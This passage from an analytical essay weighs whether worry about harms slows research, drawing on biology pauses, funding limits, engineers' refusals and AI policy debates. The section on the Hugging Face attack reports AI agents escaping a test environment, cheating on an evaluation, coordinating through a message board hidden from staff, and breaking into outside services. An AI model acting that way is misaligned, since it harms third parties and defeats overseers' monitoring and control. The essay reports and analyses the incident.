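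His plan has three steps. The first, which Anthropic immediately committed to, is to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so they can check how the company trains its models and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This needs government help, partly because agreements between competitors to hold back may be illegal. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

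The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what Amodei wanted laboratories to do with the time: improve their operations, work on alignment, study what happens inside the models, and test them more thoroughly. Nobody would have to stop training models, but many engineers would work less on making the next model more capable and more on examining the present one, with an inspector working alongside them.

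Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei about the pace and promised evaluators the same access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, as did Elon Musk in a three-word reply, but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that Altman and Musk had not endorsed the full plan. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed a slower pace but warned against leaving oversight to a few companies, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, thought regulation was not enough and wanted an immediate, indefinite moratorium on frontier development.

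President Donald Trump rejected the idea the next day. He said that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there because "whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He accepted that some regulation was necessary, without saying what kind, but thought that people were raising dangers that wouldn't happen and that winning would help with the risks. He soon called the fears "a hoax". The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes him asking when an industry's leaders had ever requested regulation that would bankrupt them. His former AI adviser David Sacks suspected that Amodei wanted rules that would protect Anthropic from newer rivals, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's suggestion that the rules would bankrupt the leaders.

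Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's President Xi Jinping also criticized Amodei's proposal, calling it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had made this reaction more likely by also supporting restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Those restrictions would help America keep its lead during a slowdown, but they would give China less reason to join one.

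Trump's reason is a version of the most common objection to any delay, that rivals will continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses game theory to describe the companies' problem. Suppose two laboratories each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point instead of 3.

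But the 4 points, like the claim that "whoever wins AI wins", depend on the winner being able to control what it has built. If a laboratory that races alone is quite likely to lose control of its system, winning might be worth only 2 points. A laboratory that expects the other to slow down then does better by slowing down too, which earns it 3 points. Racing is still better if the other races. Nobody has to force the laboratories to slow down, but each needs good evidence that the other is keeping its word, and Amodei's evaluators could provide some. Trump and Amodei disagree mainly about how much winning is worth.

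Sacks argued more simply that worried companies should slow down on their own and stop pretending they needed permission. OpenAI had already paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning after its security incidents, and Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without asking rivals to do the same. So a company can delay briefly on its own, and the laboratories somewhat overstate their case when they suggest otherwise. But a company that is only a few months ahead could lose its lead by pausing alone for a year or two.

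### Refusing the work

Some scientists have concluded that they should not do certain work. The mathematician Norbert Wiener built a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War, according to *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. When a researcher at an aircraft company later asked him for one of his wartime papers for work on guided missiles, he refused and published his reply. In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) wrote that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, giving out scientific information was no longer necessarily innocent. He argued that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had handed unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. He did not expect to publish anything else that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

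A refusal to build something can rest on a poor forecast just as easily as a decision to build it can. Wiener, for example, was partly wrong about missiles. He wrote that they could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would give civilians at home no protection. Nuclear missiles have justified much of his fear, but other guided missiles now shoot down attacks on cities.

Wiener also admitted that the company could get the paper from the government, so his protest was only a formality. In *Pure Science*, published in a socialist newspaper, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited use. Wiener soon had the same doubt about refusing to work on automation, which he expected to leave the average person with nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) argued that scientists who suppressed the new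 field would only leave it to "the most irresponsible and most venal" engineers. He advised them to explain the work to the public and keep to subjects far from war and exploitation, such as physiology. He saw only a slight hope that the good would outweigh the harm.

Weizenbaum was famous for ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that some uses of computers were wrong even if they worked, including replacing people in roles that require respect, understanding or love. He was also suspicious of redirecting work. A set of University of St Andrews lecture slides, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, includes his story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They didn't think a moral objection was enough, so they proposed scattering large numbers of landmines instead.

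Weizenbaum proposed a rule for engineers that partly answers Kelly. They should be very wary of any application whose side effects are clearly irreversible and not entirely foreseeable, and should drop it if it also meets no pressing need, or only one they could readily meet another way. Printing passes this test because scribes could never have produced books on the same scale. Weizenbaum thought speech recognition failed it. Other slides from the University of St Andrews list his reasons: it might be too expensive even for a large hospital, the navy might use it to control ships by voice, and governments might use it to monitor telephone calls.

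Weizenbaum was right that speech recognition would be used to monitor telephone calls. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency was turning recorded calls into searchable text. But speech recognition now also comes free with a phone, and it lets people who can't use their hands write and control a computer. Weizenbaum missed that need, which is a serious weakness in a rule that depends on judging both harm and need.

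Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, wanted to rule out much more. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would endanger the human species, largely because their products might copy themselves. According to Dixon, in *Manifest Technology*, Joy raised the possibility of voluntarily relinquishing research in these areas. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published that May, called this unrealistic. A broad halt to genetic engineering in 2000 would probably also have prevented or delayed the gene editing that doctors now use to treat sickle cell disease. Joy might answer that the worst of what he feared could still happen, but his warning gave no date, so nobody can test it.

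Roboticists have mostly refused narrower kinds of work. In 2014 the Canadian company Clearpath Robotics promised not to build weapons that kill without human involvement, though it kept its military customers. In 2018 more than 2,000 people, including DeepMind's three founders, signed a Future of Life Institute pledge not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. In 2022 Boston Dynamics, Clearpath and four other robot makers promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. An engineer can keep promises like these and still build almost any robot, so it is much harder to dismiss them as based on speculation that could be used to stop any work.

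However, rivals can ignore such promises. Ghost Robotics, which did not join the 2022 promise, had already let a partner mount a rifle on one of its four-legged robots. Campaigners therefore want a treaty that binds everyone. The UN Secretary-General had hoped for one by the end of 2026. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that countries meeting in Geneva that November agreed only to spend two more years developing an instrument that may not be binding. The Red Cross said that 163 states had called for negotiations. Decisions at the talks require consensus, so a few states can block what most want, and WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that activists mainly blamed Russia and the United States. Activists also say that drones able to choose and strike their own targets have already appeared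 in some conflicts. If so, countries already face the second half of Collingridge's dilemma.

Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI's robotics team in March 2026 after the company agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon. According to NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), she believed that AI had an important role in national security, but thought that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She objected to what the deal might allow, and planned to keep building "responsible physical AI" elsewhere. OpenAI replied that it had ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026), the company also said that Kalinowski had been responsible for hardware and operations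 and was not a researcher.

Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned in October over Google's existing military contracts with the United States and Israel. She had joined to work on routing electricity more efficiently, but no longer believed that the company's technology would do more good than harm.

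People who refuse may lose whatever influence they had. Kalinowski can no longer argue inside OpenAI for clearer limits, and the company may replace her with somebody who sees no need for them. Companies face the same problem. OpenAI won its contract hours after Anthropic had refused to allow unconditional military use of its models, according to AFP's *OpenAI senior robotics exec resigns over Pentagon deal* (2026). Still, Anthropic's refusal may have achieved something, because the limits OpenAI announced covered the two uses Anthropic had objected to. OpenAI might have announced those limits anyway, though, and a company's announcement is weaker than an enforceable rule.

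The objection also assumes that people who stay have influence they would lose by leaving. A chief scientist may have a good deal of influence, but a junior engineer may have almost none until she resigns and reporters ask her why. Alberto credits Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic with making worry about AI safety mainstream. Leaving OpenAI in 2020 and founding Anthropic with several colleagues gave Amodei far more say over how the industry develops AI, but it also added a competitor to the race he now wants to slow.

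Google's history supports both sides. In 2018 about 4,000 of its employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, so the protest changed what its engineers worked on. But Palantir took over much of the work. Google dropped its promise in February 2025, and by April 2026 it had signed the classified Pentagon contract that led Liguori to stop working.

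## Does concern about harm slow research?

The protest at Google probably changed who analysed the Pentagon's drone footage more than how fast the work went. The stalling argument is broader, that worry about possible harms holds back whole fields. This is hard to check because nobody can observe the same field both with and without that worry. But biologists have paused their own experiments, governments have withheld money from other experiments, and AI companies have recently paused some of their work, so there is some evidence of how much caution slows research.

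The effect of a slowdown depends on who causes it. Researchers who hold back voluntarily can choose which experiments to delay and when to resume them. A government that withholds funding also affects researchers whose work was harmless. When the public turns against a technology after an accident, the harm is no longer speculative, and it makes little sense to blame the slowdown on the people who warned of that harm.

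### Biologists who paused their own work

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a tumour virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The instructor, Robert Pollack, was horrified. He feared that the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing gene, and he urged Berg to stop the experiment. Mertz already had doubts about genetic engineering, and she dropped the plan. In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to clone animal DNA in bacteria, which was close to what Mertz had given up (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

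Concern about a speculative harm may therefore have delayed gene cloning by up to two years. The delay was probably shorter, because the methods improved in the meantime and Mertz might not have succeeded at the first attempt. She lost more than the field did, because Cohen and Boyer got the patents.

Morrow's success made other scientists more nervous. In July 1974 Berg and his colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment, which *Trust in Science* describes as putting genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into self-copying rings of DNA, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the resulting pause was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed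 it. It lasted about seven months, until February 1975, when some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that the work should resume under strict guidelines.

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments since the pause without any documented hazard to public health. It is hard to find much damage from the pause, though it should be one of the best cases for the argument that concern about harm stalls research, since a promising field stopped for a danger that turned out not to exist. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, its scientists and their partners produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and patients could buy it a few years later. Berg accepts that useful products took longer than scientists had predicted, but he blames unexpected difficulties in manipulating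 genes.

Berg organised the pause, so he is not a neutral source. The race to make insulin gives a better idea of how much the later rules slowed research. A Harvard team wanted to clone the natural human gene, which required such strict containment that the researchers had to take their experiment to a British military laboratory in 1978. Their samples were contaminated, and they ended up with a rat gene instead. Genentech's partners, who won the race, built the human gene from chemicals, a method that faced lighter restrictions. Yi notes that a third team, at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules during its work on insulin. The precautions delayed Harvard and influenced who won, but they delayed insulin itself less because scientists had more than one way to make it.

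Berg thinks the pause even helped the field, because the public trusted scientists who had raised the alarm against their own interests, and this trust helped to avoid restrictive national laws. Harsher restrictions were a real threat. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) reports that the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was debating a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT on the day in June 1976 when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its rules. Berg may be right, but the councillors might never have considered a ban if scientists hadn't publicised the danger.

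Seven months is also a much shorter pause than most people want for frontier AI, and the biologists had fewer reasons to cheat. Berg doubted that the same approach would work for later controversies, partly because economic interests had become so strong. Those interests were already appearing in 1974, when Stanford applied for its patent on the cloning techniques during the moratorium. As in that episode, many of the warnings about AI in 2026 come from people doing the work, but these people work for companies that sell the product.

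Voluntary pauses can also last longer than planned. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop making the deadly H5N1 bird flu virus more transmissible between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days but took a year to declare the moratorium over, while they waited for governments to settle on conditions for the work, according to Epstein (2025) in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. A laboratory that pauses until safety research catches up would probably also pause for longer than it planned.

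### Smaller precautions in AI

AI researchers have mostly tried milder measures. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring authors to describe the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. Submissions still rose from about 6,700 in 2019 to about 9,500 in 2020, but this is weak evidence about how more demanding measures would affect research. The field was growing quickly, and researchers had usually finished their work by the time they wrote the statement. The organisers replaced the statements with a checklist in 2021.

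Under Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, researchers who win a grant from the university's main AI funding programme can't receive the money until they have described the risks their project poses to society, proposed ways to reduce them, and answered a panel's concerns. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the review, reported on its first year, which covered 41 proposals. The panel's most common concerns included harm to minority groups and dual use. Of the researchers they surveyed, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all said they were willing to go through it again.

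If the review had seriously delayed the researchers' work, some of them would presumably have objected. But people who depend on a funder may be reluctant to criticize its procedures, and Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group, so they couldn't measure whether reviewed projects took longer or produced less. The survey better supports a different conclusion, that researchers will change a project when asked the right questions before it begins.

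Erik Fisher, who studies science policy, joined a nanotechnology laboratory at the University of Colorado and regularly talked with the engineers while their work was under way. He asked what had prompted each decision, what they had considered, what else they could do, and what might follow. He reported that these conversations led them to change some of their materials and safety practices. A later project placed doctoral students from the social sciences and humanities in about 20 laboratories in several countries, usually for 12 weeks each. The scientists sometimes found that the discussions made their experiments better as well as safer.

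These studies are evidence against the idea that reflection on harm necessarily competes with research. But they were small, the laboratories had agreed to take part, and the people reporting the benefits were often the ones who had asked the questions. None of the studies measured how many experiments a laboratory would have finished without its visitor. A weekly conversation with a sympathetic outsider is also a much smaller intervention than telling a company not to train its next model.

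In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model as a precaution. The Next Web reported that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth.

The change was meant to lower the model's score, so the lost points can't simply count as harm. Some of the loss does hurt defenders, who use the same skills to find weaknesses in their own systems. There is little sign that the model's other abilities suffered much. In December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka reported that it led models with downloadable weights on a broad index of capability. The precaution also achieved little, since a model that scores 81% on the test is still a much better hacker than its predecessor.

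### When governments withhold money

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. The decision is useful evidence of what happens when a government restricts a promising field, because economists later measured the effect unusually carefully. Bush's main concern was moral, because making new lines destroys embryos, so the decision doesn't show whether scientists should worry about speculative harms.

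*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counts how often later papers from the United States and elsewhere cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells. It does the same for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the policy affected only stem cells. The comparison tests whether Americans fell further behind in stem cells than in RNA interference. If they kept pace with foreigners in RNA interference but produced only 60 stem-cell papers for every 100 they would have produced at the same pace, the estimated loss is 40%.

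American output was 35–40% lower than expected. It was about 60% lower in 2003, the worst year, and then began to recover. By 2007 the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Leading universities recovered almost completely, helped by private money. Harvard, for example, opened a stem cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Researchers at other universities recovered less, though those who worked with foreign colleagues found it easier to continue.

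This is the best evidence for the stalling argument in any of these cases, but the timing is odd. Furman and colleagues estimate that output was already 51% lower in 2001, although Bush announced the policy in August and a project takes roughly six months to a year to produce a paper. They suggest that scientists had lost confidence after the 2000 election, when it became unclear whether the government would fund the work. If so, fear of a restriction can slow research before the restriction exists, which is close to what Robert Atkinson expected for AI. Alternatively, something else may already have been holding American researchers back.

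The 35–40% figure also depends on the choice of comparison, which makes it less certain than it looks. When Furman and colleagues compared embryonic stem cells with other kinds of stem-cell research, the American disadvantage mostly disappeared except in 2002 and 2003. They trust this comparison less because laboratories could easily move between the two fields. But if American laboratories had moved into the other kinds of stem-cell research, their output there should have risen and made the gap look larger. The policy may have discouraged American stem-cell research in general, or Americans may have been losing ground for other reasons.

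The loss is also relative to what scientists had hoped for, since Bush's policy provided the first federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argued that the policy's limits had increased worldwide funding by spurring states, companies and philanthropists to contribute. In AI, companies already pay for most of the expensive work, so a limit on government grants would mainly affect academics, who can do little frontier research anyway. A law that limited the companies themselves would be harder to get around, because there is no richer donor to replace them.

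In October 2014, the US government stopped funding certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious. Government laboratories had recently mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and somebody had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. Epstein points out that none of these incidents involved an engineered virus. The accidents had led the government to act against a harm that was still speculative, a pandemic started by an experiment.

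The funding pause lasted three years and, by the official count, affected few projects. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the pause stopped 21 proposed studies and that the NIH later exempted 10 of them. Officials then required a special review for the riskiest work, but only four proposals went through it in the next seven years.

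Virologists describe a much bigger effect in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins had to stop his laboratory's work on seasonal influenza, although he had no plans to create a new virus. When Seema Lakdawala received weakened bird flu viruses in 2017, her university's safety officers mistook them for a dangerous kind and had the police confiscate them. She hired a lawyer after the FBI called. The university eventually agreed that the viruses were harmless, but she now avoids work that might attract the same attention.

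Stories like these show how caution can spread to work that nobody meant to restrict, though they can't show how much research the field lost. In 63 of 361 responses to a survey that Epstein cites, biosafety professionals said that their institutions did research that might create the most dangerous viruses, far more than four proposals in seven years would suggest. Either many of them misunderstood the definitions or most of the risky work was escaping review, so the rules may have frightened some researchers whose work was harmless while missing some dangerous experiments. A narrower rule would be hard to write because the same methods have ordinary uses. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that about 24% of papers on adding or removing abilities in pathogens were related to vaccine development.

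A long review can itself become a reason to reject a project. One anonymous scientist told Undark that they applied for NIH money in February 2022 to study mutations in a weakened Covid virus. A special committee rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

Scientists disagree about whether the public lost much. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thinks that experiments to enhance viruses have done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran some of the most controversial ones, says they showed that countries should stockpile bird flu vaccines. If Lipsitch is right, the public lost very little when those experiments stopped, though that wouldn't excuse the interruption to Pekosz's work.

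Covid made the problem worse. According to The New York Times' *Lab Leak Fight Casts Chill Over Virology Research*, suspicion that the virus had escaped from a Chinese laboratory dried up funding for American scientists who collect or alter dangerous pathogens, even though nobody has established where the virus came from. That suspicion seems to have mattered more than years of argument among experts about possible accidents. If AI follows the same pattern, a disaster blamed on AI could hurt the field badly even if AI didn't cause it.

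### After the attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models had escaped from a controlled test environment and also attacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Before the attack, the agents had cooperated for months by leaving notes for one another on a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about.

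OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned run was still on hold, as were many smaller workloads that did not yet meet its new security standards. The company had started moving work to the more secure systems, beginning with safety research. Work on products and smaller training runs continued.

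Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. It did so partly because of the attack and partly because of a new model, Astra, which had not taken part. OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might be capable enough at cyberattacks to reach the "Critical" level in its safety policy, at which it had committed to pause development. Because the actual breach and Astra's speculative danger led to the same pause, nobody outside the company can tell how long either would have delayed development alone. Companies can also withdraw such commitments before they are needed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had withdrawn a similar promise that February.

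OpenAI wrote that the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The delay to customers seems to have been short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks after the announcement, according to Axios, and within days the company was describing a mathematical breakthrough by an even stronger model. OpenAI has not published its original schedule, so we can't know how much earlier Astra would have arrived without the safeguards.

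A short delay can be adequate. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the pause was a good sign. She argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than wait for a fixed period. The article warned that market pressure would influence how long that was.

The episode complicates the argument that concern about harm stalls research, because an accident forced at least part of the delay and more caution might have prevented it. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest and left some training runs that used tools unmonitored. Monitoring all of them would have slowed its research a little every day, but it might have caught the agents before they reached another company. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark warned in 2015 that a failure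 of control could slow the field by destroying public confidence. So far the slowdown has been much smaller than they might have feared.

The public has become wary. Hendrix (2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 59% think the use of AI is moving too quickly |
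| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 55% want companies to slow or stop development |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 77% want companies to slow or stop until safety can be evaluated |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% think AI is developing too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 71% think AI is advancing too quickly |

The rise from 59% in January to 71% in October is weak evidence that opinion changed after the attack on Hugging Face, because the two polls used different questions. Quinnipiac and CBS got answers 22 points apart within two weeks of each other, probably in large part because Quinnipiac's question mentioned safety evaluations. The January poll does show that most voters were uneasy about the pace of AI six months before the breach.

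In the CBS poll, 43% wanted companies to slow AI development and only 12% wanted them to stop it. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but the parties were less divided than they are on many American issues. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view in the AP-NORC poll, and that only 8% of all adults thought AI was developing too slowly.

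According to the stalling argument, public fear should lead politicians to restrict AI. In September, public worry was near the highest level polled that year, but the Trump administration still refused to slow AI down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." Democrats made this refusal an issue in the midterm elections, so restrictions may still come, but public alarm evidently doesn't produce them automatically.

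### Whether alarm dried up AI funding

Atkinson's 2015 prediction, that alarm could leave money only for work on controlling AI, is easier to check. Warnings became more frequent and came from more eminent people, and by 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives were comparing the danger to nuclear war. Yet companies worldwide invested about $252 billion in AI in 2024, more than 13 times as much as in 2014, according to Stanford HAI's annual surveys.

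US government spending on AI research outside defence also grew, roughly tripling between 2018 and 2022. Work on control remained a tiny part of the total. The $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety over several years was about 0.1% of what companies invested in AI in 2024 alone.

The best test is probably 2023, when researchers published a widely signed call for a six-month pause and the statement on extinction. Private investment in AI as a whole fell that year, but it had also fallen the year before. Investment in generative AI, the kind most of the warnings were about, rose about eightfold to $25 billion. Investors apparently cared much more about the enormous audience ChatGPT had just attracted than about the warnings.

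Investment might have grown even faster without the alarm, and some cautious funders may have stayed away. Natasha Lennard noted in The Intercept that AI shares fell during the alarm of September 2026, though a company's shares can fall while it spends more on research. But Atkinson predicted a collapse, which would be visible in figures this large, so he was wrong about the size of the effect and possibly about its direction.

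Concern about AI has brought money into the field at least twice. Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared that a single company would control very capable AI, and the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic thought they could develop it more safely. Both companies have since raised many billions of dollars and hired a large share of the field's best researchers. Investors who hear that a technology could transform or destroy the world may decide it is worth investing in. If warnings have changed the speed of AI development, they could well have increased it.

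### Safety work that made products better

Safety work needn't slow a technology if it also makes people want to use it. A clear example in AI is training models on human feedback about which answers people prefer, a method later used in ChatGPT. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to versions of GPT-3, a language model that was good at continuing text but often ignored what users wanted. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original with 175 billion.

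This is much better evidence of cause than most of the historical cases offer, because Ouyang and colleagues could compare models with and without the training. Even for the largest model, the training took less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used to build GPT-3. The trained models initially did worse on some standard language tests, a loss the researchers called an "alignment tax", but a change to the training removed most of it.

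However, this result depends on safety and commercial interests happening to align. Customers notice when a model follows instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to use the method whether or not it worried about safety. People may also prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, so the same training can make a product more popular and less trustworthy. Customers don't notice when the company uses 20% more computing power to monitor models in its own laboratory, and this kind of unseen safety work is the most likely to slow a company down.

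Factories traditionally kept industrial robots behind fences, because an arm strong enough to lift a car door can kill somebody standing next to it. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization published limits on how much force and pressure a robot may exert on 29 areas of the human body, drawing on experiments that measured when volunteers felt pain. Manufacturers could then design arms to meet those limits, and factory owners no longer had to rely only on a manufacturer's assurance that an arm was safe.

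Robots that work beside people then became much more common. According to the International Federation of Robotics, they made up just under 3% of new industrial robots in 2017 and about 10% in 2023. The standard doesn't explain all of this growth, since companies had sold such robots since 2008 and they were becoming cheaper and easier to program. But it is difficult to argue that concern about crushed fingers held this part of the industry back, because these robots have to be safe to work beside.

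To be safe, a robot that might touch somebody has to move more slowly or push less hard than one behind a fence, so it often does less work in an hour. Rodney Brooks's company, Rethink Robotics, gave its Baxter robot springy joints that made collisions much less dangerous but also made the robot less precise, and many factories needed precision. The company closed in 2018 after disappointing sales, while competitors with stiffer arms and good collision sensors continued to grow.

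## Can engineers foresee harm, and is it their job?

An engineer designing a robot arm can calculate how hard it will hit a hand and look up whether the blow will hurt. Engineers can predict few harms from AI that precisely. If they mostly guess wrong, a speculative harm is a poor reason to choose one project over another, however serious it would be. Even an engineer who guesses right may not be the person who should decide what to do about the harm.

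### Forecasts that people can now check

A few well-known forecasts show several ways engineers can be wrong, some of which matter more than others when choosing a project. But we can't tell from these forecasts how often engineers are wrong, partly because people remember the embarrassing ones.

In 2016 the first AI100 panel wrote that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future, as GeekWire reported at the time. Ten years later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an evaluation. Nobody had ordered them to break in, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), an account of the third AI100 report.

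The first panel could reasonably reply that this doesn't refute its statement, because the models were pursuing a good score on a test that people had set them. But the panel had offered the statement as a reason not to see AI as an imminent threat, which assumed that a dangerous AI would need long-term goals of its own. The models did their damage without any. Rodney Brooks made a similar assumption in 2014 when he listed everything a malevolent machine would require.

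Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* that the newest panel concluded that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". In February 2026, Yoshua Bengio had similarly told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", when frontier models began to show early signs of deception and cheating.

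At the end of 2015, Robert Atkinson thought fully autonomous AI was closer to a century away than a decade, and his think tank, ITIF (2016), later listed the idea that AI will kill us among the myths that could hold the technology back. He was arguably right to reject the shorter estimate, since the decade has passed and people still argue about whether any system is fully autonomous. The longer estimate looks much more doubtful. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, and the researchers gave all but six at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. According to Smith, by November 2026 the newest AI100 panel thought that AI was already transforming mathematics and software development, which people had believed to be beyond its reach.

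Starting long-term safety research too early would waste part of a few careers, while starting it too late could do far more harm. To justify calling such research premature, Atkinson needed a very reliable estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, and nobody had one. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but they didn't expect an even chance of machines being able to do every *job* until 2116. These forecasts are about 70 years apart even though they describe nearly the same event.

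AI doesn't always arrive sooner than experts expect, either. Grace and colleagues had also asked about 18 of the tasks in 2016, and by the later surveys the expected dates for 15 of them had moved further away.

People often call OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 a false alarm. In February 2019 the company announced the language model, which could continue a text for several paragraphs, but held back the full version in case people used it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It then released larger versions in stages. Two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy that August. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

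The alarm about GPT-2 itself was false, but the technology did turn out to be harmful. Infobae reports that criminals now use cloned voices for fraud and extortion, and that fake sexual images made without the subject's consent rose 1,600% between 2023 and 2025. Americans lost nearly $21 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, and the AI100 panel blames AI for much of the increase.

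Propaganda seems to have been a smaller problem so far. The International AI Safety Report, an annual review that Bengio chairs, found little evidence in early 2026 that malicious actors were using AI for manipulation on a large scale, according to Antena 3's *Deepfake-urile se răspândesc, iar companionii AI devin tot mai populari*. The AI100 panel, however, says people have already used fake videos to influence elections. OpenAI correctly predicted that people would use such models to deceive one another, but it was several years early and worried about writing, whereas voices and pictures later did much of the damage.

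Forecasts of mass unemployment have gone wrong in a different way. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They gave truck drivers a 79% chance of being automated and application developers about 4%. The 2016 AI100 panel also expected the short-term job losses to be in transport.

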